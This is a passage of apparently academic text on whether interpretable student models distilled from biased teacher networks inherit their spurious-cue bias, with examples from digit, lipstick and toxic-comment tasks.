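In the paired-digit task, the model identifies the left digit, and the label of the right digit is the cue. The two match in 90% of images. On the other 10%, removing the cue raised performance by 10.7 points, but the student lost 7.4 of those points by learning from the biased teacher. In the lipstick task, the student lost almost nothing in the worst-performing group.

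The student for toxic comments is a logistic regression over words, so it is closer to an interpretable model than the small networks in the other two tasks. If someone replaced the identity term in each comment with the least favourable one, the teacher's accuracy would fall to 74.9%, while the student's would stay at 89.6%. The table has no results by group for this student, so it is unclear how much of the teacher's bias the student learned from the remaining words.

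Other experiments, including those by Chormai and colleagues and by Bassi and colleagues, randomize or reverse a cue for neural students. The main evidence for an interpretable student of a debiased image network is the Waterbirds trial by Ghosh and colleagues, which doesn't transfer the student to a new image dataset.

A teacher's results under a reversed cue don't show how its student would perform, even if the two agree closely on data with the training skew. A student with 98% fidelity on that data can still disagree with its teacher on 40% of bias-conflicting images. In a test set where 95% of images are bias-conflicting, that would mean disagreement on 38% of all images. Testing an interpretable student alongside each corrected network on Müller and Berens' balanced and reversed test sets would measure this disagreement directly.
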